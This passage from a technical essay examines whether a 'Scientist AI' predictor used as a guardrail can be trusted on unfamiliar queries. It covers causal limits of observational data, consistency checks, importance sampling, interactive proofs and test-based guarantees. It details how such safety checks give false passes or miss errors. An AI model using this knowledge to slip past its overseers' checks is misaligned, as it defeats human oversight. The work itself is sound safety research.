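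Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves mostly chose legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks had kept the information needed to answer their training questions, but not all the information needed to answer other questions.

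In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions, their network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and extended it. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the forces.

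The difference matters for interventions because an ellipse gives the right prediction only while nothing disturbs the planet. Producing that difference took knowledge of physics, namely that in Newtonian mechanics two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. These experiments show that a network *can* acquire the structure behind its training data if its design suits the subject. Nobody knows what design would suit questions about drugs or elections.

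The Scientist AI would also train on questions about forces, so it might avoid this mistake. But it could make the same kind of mistake on any type of question missing from its training.

### What observations leave open

Questions about interventions are the most important to include. Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy has three levels: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains, each level determines the ones below it. For example, an observational query is an interventional query in which nobody intervenes.

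Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, observational data leave some answers about interventions and counterfactuals undetermined. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes this result, which is called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, so the exceptions are as rare as getting exactly one half when picking a number at random between 0 and 1.

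In the garden, for example, the 27 answers without interventions also fit a second garden where the arrow between rain and the sprinkler is reversed, so that running the sprinkler makes rain less likely. The two gardens differ on 21 of the other 48 answers. A network could get all 27 exactly right, and we still wouldn't know which garden's answers it would give to those 21.

The gap can be large even when the observational answers are simple to describe. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which a description of fixed length can cover all the observational answers, while the interventional answers need a number of bits proportional to n². The number of pairs of variables grows at the same rate, and 50 variables have 1,225 pairs. In such a world, a network that answers every observational query correctly might have learned almost nothing about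 what causes what.

We can still often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone if we know the arrows, as we did for the visitor and the sprinkler. Researchers rely on this when an experiment would be unethical, such as one that puts pregnant women under stress to study the effect on the fetus. But the arrows have to come from another source, such as other experiments or knowledge of which event came first.

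The 2026 design therefore includes do() queries in training, which Bengio and colleagues suggest generating from sampled pieces of causal models. Training on these queries teaches the network what the world model implies about interventions, but it provides no evidence about which arrows are right. If the data can't distinguish the two gardens and both have the same prior probability, the posterior probability of rain given do(sprinkler = on) is the average of 0.20 and 0.05, or about 0.12. This is the correct posterior answer given the data, but it doesn't match the true probability in either garden, and more observations of the same kind won't change it. Adding experimental results to the dataset would help, but only for the mechanisms those experiments tested.

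### Recovering a model from a competent agent

Perhaps a system that copes with enough different situations must have learned the causal structure, whatever its design. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this for agents that make decisions. A small example shows the method. An agent bets on whether the grass will be wet, and we tell it how we are going to interfere: with probability q we hose the grass, and otherwise we switch the sprinkler off for the day. A good agent bets on wet grass once

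q + (1 − q) · P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) > 0.5.

If it changes its bet at q = 0.39, the unknown probability must be 0.11 / 0.61, or about 0.18, so we can recover this causal quantity from yes-or-no bets alone.

Richens and Everitt's general result concerns an agent that decides optimally under every mixture of interventions of this simple kind. For almost all such decision problems, the agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, including the arrows. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered numbers have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, as when someone bets on the weather. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that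 assumption.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents with goals that take several steps. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, we can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

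√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as "this action has that result at most k times in n tries" and "it has that result more than k times", for different values of k. The value at which the agent switches from one goal to the other shows how often it acts as if the result occurs.

The guarantee is loose for goals of moderate length. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.11, and tightening it to 0.01 requires goals of more than 5,000 steps. For a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 51 is nearly seven times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may therefore never have to learn about rare transitions. They also proved that an agent need not have learned any of these probabilities if its goals concern only the next state. *General Agents Contain World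 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly and to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 0.5.

These theorems assume competence across a wide range of tasks and conclude that a model can be recovered, whereas we want to know whether training on a few queries produces wide competence. The theorem for multi-step goals comes closest to what we need. As stated, it assumes success on every goal with up to n steps, and Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only n of them. A short list of well-chosen tasks can therefore be enough to show that an agent's choices contain an accurate world model, much as seven answers are enough to determine the garden's joint distribution.

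The agent still may not apply the model to everything. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, yet the world models recovered from the agents' choices had low average error. Those choices therefore contained the information needed for success. A predictor could similarly give the right answers to all the queries that define a world model but wrong answers to queries that follow from it.

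### When the model is wrong

We could avoid that problem by computing answers directly from an explicit model where inference is feasible. But then an error in the model affects many answers. If it rains on 30% of days but the garden's model uses 20%, 33 of the 75 answers are wrong. In a table of separately learned answers, one wrong entry affects only one query.

Small errors also multiply over long lists of facts. Suppose a rainy day follows a rainy day with probability 0.62, but the model uses 0.60. Its probability for 30 more rainy days in a row is then too low by a factor of about 2.7. A network trained on simulations from the model will learn the same error. More computing power will only make the network match the wrong model more closely, and comparing the network's answers with the model's can't reveal the error.

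A missing cause can be worse than a wrong number because it can make a model certain of something false. In the garden model, the probability of rain given wet grass and no sprinkler is exactly 1. If dew wets the grass on 10% of the days with neither rain nor sprinkler, the true probability is about 0.80. Worden warns of a similar gap in world models meant to control AI systems. Many descriptions of these models concentrate on physics, but an AI system's actions can also do harm through the way people react to them. A guardrail whose world model left out those reactions would underestimate the resulting harm in every query that involved it.

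Bengio and colleagues warn that a system relying on a single learned model can find "false treasures", opportunities that exist in the model but not in reality. To guard against this, the Scientist AI averages over many theories. Averaging helps if some theory in the mixture includes the missing cause. The 2026 design therefore requires at least one of the possible theories to be correct. Bengio and colleagues consider this reasonable because the theories can be programs of any length.

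We also have to find a correct theory. The 50-variable model takes up less than a kilobyte, but there are about 10²¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length. If we know the order of events and can observe every variable, we can narrow the search by scoring each variable's possible parents separately, which takes about 250,000 scores. We can't do this when there are hidden causes. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and acknowledge that we can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. They suggest starting from theories that human scientists have already proposed.

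The network can also affect which theories the system keeps. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability of the data under it, and in the 2025 proposal the inference network may estimate this probability. If a theory makes inference difficult, the network will tend to underestimate the probability, and the theory loses weight. Bengio and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, since it favours usable approximations, such as chemistry in place of quantum physics for large molecules. But if the network gives poor answers in some area, the system can also reject a correct theory of that area and then train on simulations from the remaining theories.

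## Can an answer be checked when the question is asked?

Only a tiny fraction of the possible queries will ever be asked. If we could check each answer before anyone relied on it, the system could withhold any answer that failed, and the network wouldn't have to be right about the queries that are never asked. For the most important queries, a check might be worthwhile even if it took a thousand times as much computation as the answer.

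A check has to work on unfamiliar queries. A second network trained to spot wrong answers would have its own distribution of training queries and its own gaps. Other kinds of check rely on the rules of probability, an explicit world model, step-by-step reasoning or a mathematical proof.

### Agreement between answers

Suppose a predictor answers four queries about a new garden. It gives 0.3 for rain, 0.9 for wet grass given rain, 0.2 for wet grass given no rain, and 0.85 for rain given wet grass. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers imply

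Q(rain | wet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

The fourth answer should therefore be 0.66, so a coherence check flags the 0.85. We don't need to know whether it rained, or anything else about the garden, to run this check. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong, because 0.85 would be about right if the probability of wet grass without rain were 0.07 instead of 0.2.

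*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applies ten rules of this kind to language models that forecast news events. It treats a model's answers as prices in a betting market and measures the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting their contradictions. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for a violation. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.10 away from 1, but those answers allow a profit of about 0.06, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

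The table gives results for four of the rules on questions from prediction markets. The violation rates are for o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The correlations are across several forecasters, and a high value means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
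| Paraphrases of a question get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 |
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| Averaging over whether B happens leaves P(A) unchanged | 47% | 0.20 |

So coherence is some evidence of accuracy, especially for conditional probabilities. On a second set of questions, generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for the third rule and −0.36 for negation. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that the correlation arises partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

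Adjusting GPT-4o mini's answers to fit one coherence rule made it violate that rule less often, but didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate or improve its results on the other rules. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 satisfies three of the four rules in the table and fails only the rule about P(A and B), since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

A predictor can also pass every coherence check and still be wrong. If it computes all its answers from one joint distribution, they agree with each other, even if that distribution has rain on 70% of days and the true figure is 20%. A predictor that ignores its data and answers from the prior is also coherent, but can be wrong. In the example with the gardener and the timer, it would give 0.30 as the probability that the sprinkler is on given rain, although the posterior answer is about 0.16.

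The related queries may be unfamiliar too. To check, as we did with the rain, an answer that depends on 40 facts, we need three other answers that each depend on 39 or 40 facts. If the network has learned little about such long lists, all four answers may be wrong but consistent with each other. We also can't check everything at once. Suppose the predictor gives probability 1 to each condition on a list for the hundred coins. Those answers are coherent if and only if some outcome satisfies the whole list, so checking them means solving 3-SAT.

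### Training on coherence

A coherence rule can also serve as a training signal. Marvin Schmitt and colleagues introduced self-consistency losses for amortized inference in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023). By Bayes' rule, multiplying a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under it, then dividing by the hypothesis's posterior probability, gives the overall probability of the evidence, so the result must be the same for every hypothesis.

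With the correct answer for the new garden, the calculation gives 0.27 / 0.66 ≈ 0.41 for "rain" and 0.14 / 0.34 ≈ 0.41 for "no rain". With the answer of 0.85, it gives 0.32 and 0.93. The loss penalises the variance of the logarithms of these values. To compute the loss, we need to observe wet grass, but we don't need to know whether it rained, so a network can train on real cases whose answers nobody knows.

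Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that only the true posterior minimises this loss if the prior and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis are known. This holds for any source of observations, as long as the network learns to satisfy the rule on them.

In one experiment, a network learned to infer ten unknown numbers from noisy measurements. It trained on 1,024 simulated cases centred on 0, and the self-consistency loss used another 32 unlabelled cases centred on 3. Without this loss, the network failed completely on measurements centred on 2 or more. Adding it kept the network nearly exact even beyond 3, and as few as four unlabelled cases clearly improved the results. In a model of air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the loss used data from eight countries,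 and the network then agreed with a slow reference method for 14 of the 15.

This is good evidence that a known world model can help a network generalize beyond its simulated training data. But the proof no longer applies if the network also has to learn the probability of the evidence. For example, a pair of networks can assign each observation the same probability under every hypothesis and return the prior as the posterior. This minimises the self-consistency loss, although the networks have learned nothing. Mishra and colleagues therefore combine the loss with ordinary training on simulated cases. They still found a improvement when both parts were learned, but it was smaller. A predictor that has to supply every probability itself is in the same weaker position.

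### Recomputing the answer

With an explicit world model, we can test an answer against the model. Adding up the probabilities of every possible explanation of the evidence takes too long, but we can quickly compute the model's probability for any single complete explanation. Importance sampling draws explanations from a proposal distribution, here the network's own, and corrects their proportions with weights. Each weight is the world model's joint probability of the explanation and the evidence, divided by the network's probability of proposing that explanation.

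Take the original garden and the evidence of wet grass, which has three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Probability with wet grass | Network's proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler on | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rain, sprinkler off | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.324 |
| No rain, sprinkler on | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The network's own answer for rain is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. In 1,000 draws, we expect the three explanations about 100, 500 and 400 times, with total weights of 18, 162 and 320. The two explanations that include rain have 180 of the total weight of 500, so the corrected answer is 0.36, which matches the true probability. The average weight, 0.50, is also an estimate of the probability of wet grass.

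The weights show how good the proposal was. If the network had proposed explanations in exactly the right proportions, all the weights would be equal. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how close they are to equal. Here the 1,000 weighted draws are as informative as about 800 draws from the true posterior, an efficiency of 80%. If a few explanations have nearly all the weight, the efficiency is close to zero and the check fails.

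Dax, Green and colleagues used this method in astronomy in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022). Their network, DINGO, takes the signal from two merging black holes and proposes values for their masses, spins, distance and other properties. The weights are then calculated from the physics of the signal. On 42 real events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the signals and 4.4% with another. For one event, the network's initial answers differed visibly from those of a standard method, and weighting reduced the largest discrepancy in any one property more than twentyfold.

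The check also flagged inputs that were expected to mislead the network. Efficiency fell to about 0.001% on a recording that contained a burst of detector noise but no signal, and to about 0.01% on signals the researchers had altered to fool the network. A low efficiency shows that the answer needs further checking, but it doesn't identify the cause.

These corrections take far longer to compute than the original answers. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) report that their network can propose thousands of solutions in about a second, but producing 10,000 corrected samples took between 3 minutes and 35 hours on 16 processor cores, depending on the event. Of the 38 real events they analysed, 29 reached an efficiency above 1%, which they consider good enough for practical use.

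The correction moves the answer closer to the world model's answer, which may itself be wrong. When Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to real detector noise, the corrected answers were slightly overconfident about extreme values because the model assumes a simpler kind of noise. Taking more draws would not fix this error.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

The check can also give a false pass. Suppose the network never proposes a dry day with the sprinkler on. It proposes "rain, sprinkler on" 10% of the time and "rain, sprinkler off" 90% of the time. The weights are equal, at 0.018 / 0.10 = 0.18 and 0.162 / 0.90 = 0.18, so the efficiency is 100%, and the corrected probability of rain is 1 instead of 0.36. The network has missed 64% of the posterior probability, but the weights don't show this because nobody computes a weight for the missing explanation.

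Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, found the same failure in larger problems. The correct distribution had eight modes, which are separate groups of good explanations. A sampler that reproduced one mode had an efficiency of about 99% but missed 87% of the probability. Trained networks that found two modes had efficiencies of 91% to 97% but missed 78% to 87% of the probability. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) explains that efficiency is insensitive to missed modes when all the samples come from the network.

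The average weight can help us check an answer. In the garden example, it is 0.18 instead of 0.50, so the sample underestimates the probability of wet grass. We can detect this gap if we know the probability from another source, but an estimate from the same network may be wrong in the same way.

Training can make missed modes less likely. The penalty −log q becomes infinite if the network gives probability 0 to something that happens, so training with it discourages zero probabilities. Dax and colleagues trained DINGO with a penalty of this kind. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) found that, in simulated physical fields, missed modes became a worse problem as the system grew, but that this kind of training handled larger systems better. However, the penalty applies only to training queries, and a run-time check is supposed to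 protect us on the others.

A very small proposal probability is nearly as bad as zero. If the network proposes the dry day with the sprinkler on once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 90% of the time, and the efficiency is then 100% again. If the sample happens to include that explanation, its weight of 3,200 reduces the effective sample size to about 1, and the check fails, as it should.

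Xu proposes a separate search for missed modes, run from many starting points. In 60 tests, this method cleared 16 samplers, and its estimate of the missing probability was accurate to within 0.01 for 15 of them. For the other, the search found only four of the eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29. Xu also proves that no method can rule out a missed mode by evaluating the target at finitely many points with limited precision, because a narrow peak may lie between those points.

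Small errors multiply even when the network misses nothing. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of draws must be roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the correct distribution of the logarithm of the correct probability divided by the proposed one. For independent statements, these divergences add up, so the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of statements. The table assumes explanations made of independent statements, each true with posterior probability 0.9.

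| Statements in each explanation | Draws if the network proposes 0.8 for each | Draws if the network proposes 0.5 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2.5 million |
| 100 | 39 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶⁰ |

Importance sampling can therefore correct a good network on queries with fairly short explanations, but not a poor network on long ones.

If a specified harm has a posterior probability of one in a million, even a network that proposes explanations in the right proportions needs about a million draws, on average, to produce one harmful scenario. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate bound for such rare events. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sharpens this bound into a single necessary and sufficient condition. The remedy is to propose harmful scenarios much more often than they occur and use the weights to correct for this, but then the network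 must have learned what those scenarios look like.

### Reasoning in steps

The Scientist AI can also spend more computation on a hard query without an explicit world model. Its Explainer proposes a small set of intermediate statements, sometimes with a structure that links them. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system samples truth values for those statements using the predictor Q's probabilities, obtains an answer for each sample and averages the answers.

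In the garden example, when asked about rain given wet grass, the Explainer might propose the statement "the sprinkler is on". Given wet grass, an accurate predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.676, and puts the probability of rain at about 0.053 if the sprinkler is on and 1 if it is off. The weighted average is 0.676 × 0.053 + 0.324 × 1 = 0.36, the same as the direct answer.

The two must be equal for any coherent predictor, whatever the Explainer proposes. o1-mini violated this rule, the fourth in the table of coherence checks, in 47% of cases. The Explainer can therefore change an answer only where the predictor is incoherent. It improves the answer if Q is more accurate on the intermediate queries than on the original one.

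These queries are usually no shorter than the original. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient with 40 test results will recover, and the Explainer proposes the intermediate statement "the patient has disease D". Predicting recovery from the disease may be easy, but the predictor still has to work out the probability of the disease from all 40 results. Later queries include those 40 results and at least one intermediate statement.

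Steps help most when each one depends on only a few conditions. For the hallway light with 40 switches, the Explainer could propose "an odd number of the first two switches are up", then the same statement for the first three, and so on. Each new statement depends only on whether the previous one is true and on the position of one more switch. Those four cases are enough to learn the rule, so the predictor could succeed on the full query even though training on every shorter query taught it only to answer 0.5. But each step still comes with a list of all 40 switches, so either the network has to learn to ignore the irrelevant ones, or the designer needs a world model that shows which conditions can be dropped.

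Errors also build up. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right value at each of the 39 steps, the averaged answer assigns a probability of only about 0.73 to the right state of the light.

Bengio and colleagues value the steps partly because people can inspect them. They argue that training would penalise an explanation that is plausible at every step but harmful in its conclusion, since it penalises steps that don't support the conclusion. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues add that a person or another AI can ask the system to justify each argument in more detail, as scientists do in peer review. This makes a large error in one step easier to find, but it is less effective against many small errors. Suppose a harm requires ten events, each with a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, so that the harm's probability is about 0.35. If the predictor answers 0.8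 at each step, none of the ten answers looks unreasonable, but the resulting probability is about 0.11.

The same network evaluates every step, so a consistent mistake can persist through any number of steps. For example, the predictor that treats do(sprinkler = on) as an observation gives rain a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.22 when the grass is wet. It will make the same mistake in each intermediate query that contains the intervention, and if its answers are otherwise coherent, the average is again 0.05. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "not an independent source of truth". Comparing the direct answer with the averaged one is therefore a coherence check, and it can miss a consistent mistake.

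### Answers with proofs

Some answers come with evidence that anyone can verify. Suppose the predictor's answer is that the master coin landed heads with probability at least 1/2, given the list of conditions and the lit lamp. The predictor can support this answer with one outcome of the hundred coins that satisfies the list, which we can check condition by condition. The check doesn't depend on how the predictor found the outcome or whether it had trained on a similar list.

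An example proves only a lower bound on a probability. For the garden, one complete day proves that rain and wet grass occur together with probability at least 0.162, and another proves that wet grass without rain has probability at least 0.32. Together, they place the probability of rain given wet grass between 0.162 and 0.68. With a hundred fair coins, each outcome has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a handful of examples would barely narrow the range.

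Showing that no example exists is also much harder. If every list without a solution had a short proof that it has none, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. This matters for guardrails, which usually have to establish that a harm is improbable, while a single scenario can prove only that the harm is possible.

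An interactive proof can establish an exact count. A weak verifier asks random questions of a powerful prover, which it doesn't need to trust. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol, which lets the verifier check a sum over exponentially many terms without adding them up.

For two coins, the condition that at least one is heads can be written as g(a, b) = a + b − ab, where a is 1 if the first coin is heads and 0 if it is tails, and b is defined likewise for the second. The formula equals 1 for each outcome that satisfies the condition and 0 for the other. The prover claims that g sums to 3 over all four outcomes.

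1. The prover sends s₁(a) = a + 1, which it says is the sum of g over both values of b. The verifier confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3. It then picks a random number for a, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 6.
2. The prover sends s₂(b) = 5 − 4b, which it says is g(5, b). The verifier confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 6, picks another random number, say 7, and computes s₂(7) = −23.
3. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 directly and accepts the claim.

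Numbers such as 5 and 7 make lying difficult, even though they don't describe real coins. Suppose the prover claims a count of 4 and sends 2a + 1, which passes the first test because 1 + 3 = 4. This formula agrees with the correct one, a + 1, only at a = 0. At a = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover now has to defend another false value. The last step exposes the lie unless a random choice is a value where a false formula and the correct one agree.

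The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime. With a hundred coins, 400 conditions and a 39-digit prime, it takes a hundred rounds, and the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻³⁵. The verifier can then use the count, #φ, to calculate the exact posterior probability, #φ / (#φ + 1). The same method can check sums of probabilities in other explicit world models, including the two sums whose ratio gives a conditional probability.

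This method requires little computation from the verifier but can require too much from the prover. In the lamp example, the prover must compute the exact number of solutions and many related sums, and no network of practical size can do this for every list unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Proofs are more promising for long calculations that a large computer can complete. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended the approach to such calculations, provided they can run largely in parallel, so that a much weaker computer can check the result.

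Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum applied interactive proofs to neural networks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a network to answer a question and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The network can learn from records of successful proofs or from rewards given when the verifier accepts. In their experiments, the network computes greatest common divisors. For 12 and 18, it could answer 6 and add that 6 = 18 − 12. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger.

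Requiring the network to prove each answer to a verifier comes closest to making coverage unnecessary. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on *every* input, including inputs unlike anything in training. Poor coverage can still prevent the network from finding a proof, but the user then gets no answer instead of a wrong one. But we have to define the correct answer exactly enough for a program to check it, which is easy for a divisor but requires a complete world model for a question about a new drug.

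### Which model to trust

The checks that work without a trusted world model are also the ones that a false but coherent predictor can pass.

| Check | Trusted world model needed? | Cost per query | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence rules | No | A few extra answers | Answers can agree and be false |
| The Explainer's steps | No | Several answers per sample | The same network judges each step |
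| Importance sampling | Yes | Grows exponentially with the divergence | The network may miss explanations |
| A satisfying example | Yes | One pass through the conditions | It proves only a lower bound |
| Sum-check | Yes | Small for the verifier, up to exponential for the prover | Finding the proof may be infeasible |

The Scientist AI's posterior averages over many causal theories, so it has no single trusted model. Under one explicit theory, a checker could confirm that the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.36. To confirm the full posterior answer, it would also have to check the weight of every theory that matters. Each weight depends on the probability of the entire dataset under that theory, including all of the theory's assumptions about unobserved causes. This is a far larger sum than the one in the user's query, although the system could compute it once and reuse it for every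 query.

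## What can training and test distributions guarantee?

Most answers will reach users without a proof or a trusted world model to check them against. We can still test a sample of answers, but what the results imply about the rest depends on how the tested queries relate to the queries that arise in use. The table lists the main kinds of guarantee, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the guarantee limits | What it assumes |
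|---|---|
| The average failure rate on queries like those in the tests | Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution |
| The average error on somewhat different queries | No query is more than C times likelier in deployment than in training |
| Every failure that at most t conditions trigger | Failures need only a few conditions |
| Wrong answers on arbitrary queries, if the system may decline to answer | The correct answers follow some rule from a known, limited class |
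| The total chance of a catastrophe over a long run | A limited class of rules, a mentor to ask, and similar right actions in similar situations |

### Testing on the queries that arise in use

Suppose N test queries are drawn independently from the deployment-query distribution λ, and the predictor fails on a share p of λ. The probability that all N tests succeed is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N (because ln 20 is about 3). Passing all N tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

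A million clean tests bound the failure rate at three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. We would need three billion clean tests to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

The bound doesn't depend on how many queries are possible or on what the network trained on. It also covers queries that nobody has asked before, as long as they are as common in the tests as in use. We can estimate how common they are with a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a log contains N queries, the probability that the next query is new is roughly the number of queries that occur exactly once in the log, divided by N. This works because a query removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one, and it is absent from the rest of the log exactly when it occurred only once.

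Suppose a hospital's log has a million queries, of which 200,000 occur only once. About 20% of future queries will then be new. If we draw a million test queries from λ, about 200,000 of them will be missing from the log, and if the predictor passes all of these, its failure rate on such queries is at most about 3/200,000. For a guardrail whose queries include a long history, almost every query in the log would occur once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to 1, but the 3/N bound would still hold. The huge number of possible queries therefore does not prevent a guarantee about *average* performance under λ.

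A predictor can do well on average and still do poorly on a small group of queries. If questions about a certain drug make up one query in 100,000, a million tests include about ten of them. Even if the predictor answers all ten correctly, its failure rate on those questions could still be 26%.

Testers also have to recognise a failure. For the Scientist AI, a failure is a large gap between the predictor's answer and the posterior answer, and testers seldom know the posterior answer. Often they learn only whether the event happened, and one outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If testers recognise only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/N to 6/N. The 3/N bound also doubles if developers test 20 networks on the same queries and release one that passes, because it must then hold for all 20 at once.

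### When deployment differs from training

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that a system in general use will inevitably meet queries unlike its training queries, partly because the world keeps changing. In one of Plaut's examples, networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from a single hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital.

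We can bound the damage if we know how far the two distributions differ. Write e(x, y) for the predictor's error on a query and C for the largest density ratio, λ(x, y)/π(x, y), over all queries. Then

Σ λ(x, y) · e(x, y) = Σ [λ(x, y)/π(x, y)] · π(x, y) · e(x, y) ≤ C · Σ π(x, y) · e(x, y).

The left side is the average error in deployment, and the sum on the right is the average error in training. Deployment error is therefore at most C times training error. If the average squared error in training is 0.0001 and C is 10, the average in deployment is at most 0.001.

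But C can be enormous even when the two distributions look similar. Suppose a doctor's predictor trains on records with 50 possible test results, and a random mask reveals each result half the time. In deployment, each result is known more often, and nothing else changes. The density ratio is largest for a record with all 50 results.

| Chance that each result is known in deployment | Largest density ratio C |
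|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100 |
| 0.75 | 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million |
| 1 | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |

In the last row, the hospital always orders all 50 tests. To guarantee an average squared error of 0.01 there, the average squared error in training would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷. If deployment includes any query with no weight in training, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

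The bound is pessimistic because it allows for all the errors to fall on the queries with the largest ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared error in deployment is also at most the root-mean-square density ratio, calculated under π, times the square root of the training average. In the first row of the table, the root-mean-square ratio is about 2.7, so a training average of 0.0001 guarantees at most 0.027 in deployment, whereas the bound with C = 9,100 guarantees only 0.91. Neither bound helps in the other two rows. The predictor may still do well on complete records if it generalizes well, but the density ratio gives no reason to expect that.

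### Covering every small combination

Testers can choose queries so that every small combination of conditions occurs in at least one test, rather than sampling queries in proportion to their use. For three yes-or-no facts, four tests cover every pair: all three true, only the first true, only the second true, and only the third true. Any two of the facts take all four combinations of true and false across these tests. This set is called a covering array of strength 2. The reduction in tests grows with the number of facts. For ten yes-or-no facts, 13 tests can cover every combination of true and false for any three facts, while covering every combination for all ten takes 1,024.

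A short calculation shows why so few tests are enough. Suppose each of n variables can be unknown, known to be true or known to be false, and each test picks one of these three states at random for every variable. A test contains a particular combination of t conditions with probability 1/3ᵗ, so N tests all miss it with probability below e^(−N/3ᵗ). The number of such combinations is 3ᵗ times the number of ways to choose t variables from n. If N is at least 3ᵗ times the natural logarithm of the number of combinations, we expect to miss fewer than one on average, so some set of N tests must miss none. There are at most (3n)ᵗ combinations, and the logarithm of this bound is t·ln(3n). For a fixed t, the number of tests needed therefore grows at most logarithmically with n.

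| Conditions in each combination (t) | Tests that suffice for 100 variables | Tests that suffice for a million variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 263 |
| 3 | 413 | 1,160 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 | 10²¹ | 6 × 10²¹ |

If a failure occurs whenever some group of at most t conditions holds, whatever the other conditions are, these tests are certain to trigger it. This requires no assumption about λ. Testers still need to recognise the failure, and having to avoid impossible combinations complicates the design of the array. The 16 tasks that Wang and colleagues used to train their robots included every pair of choices, so they formed an array of strength 2.

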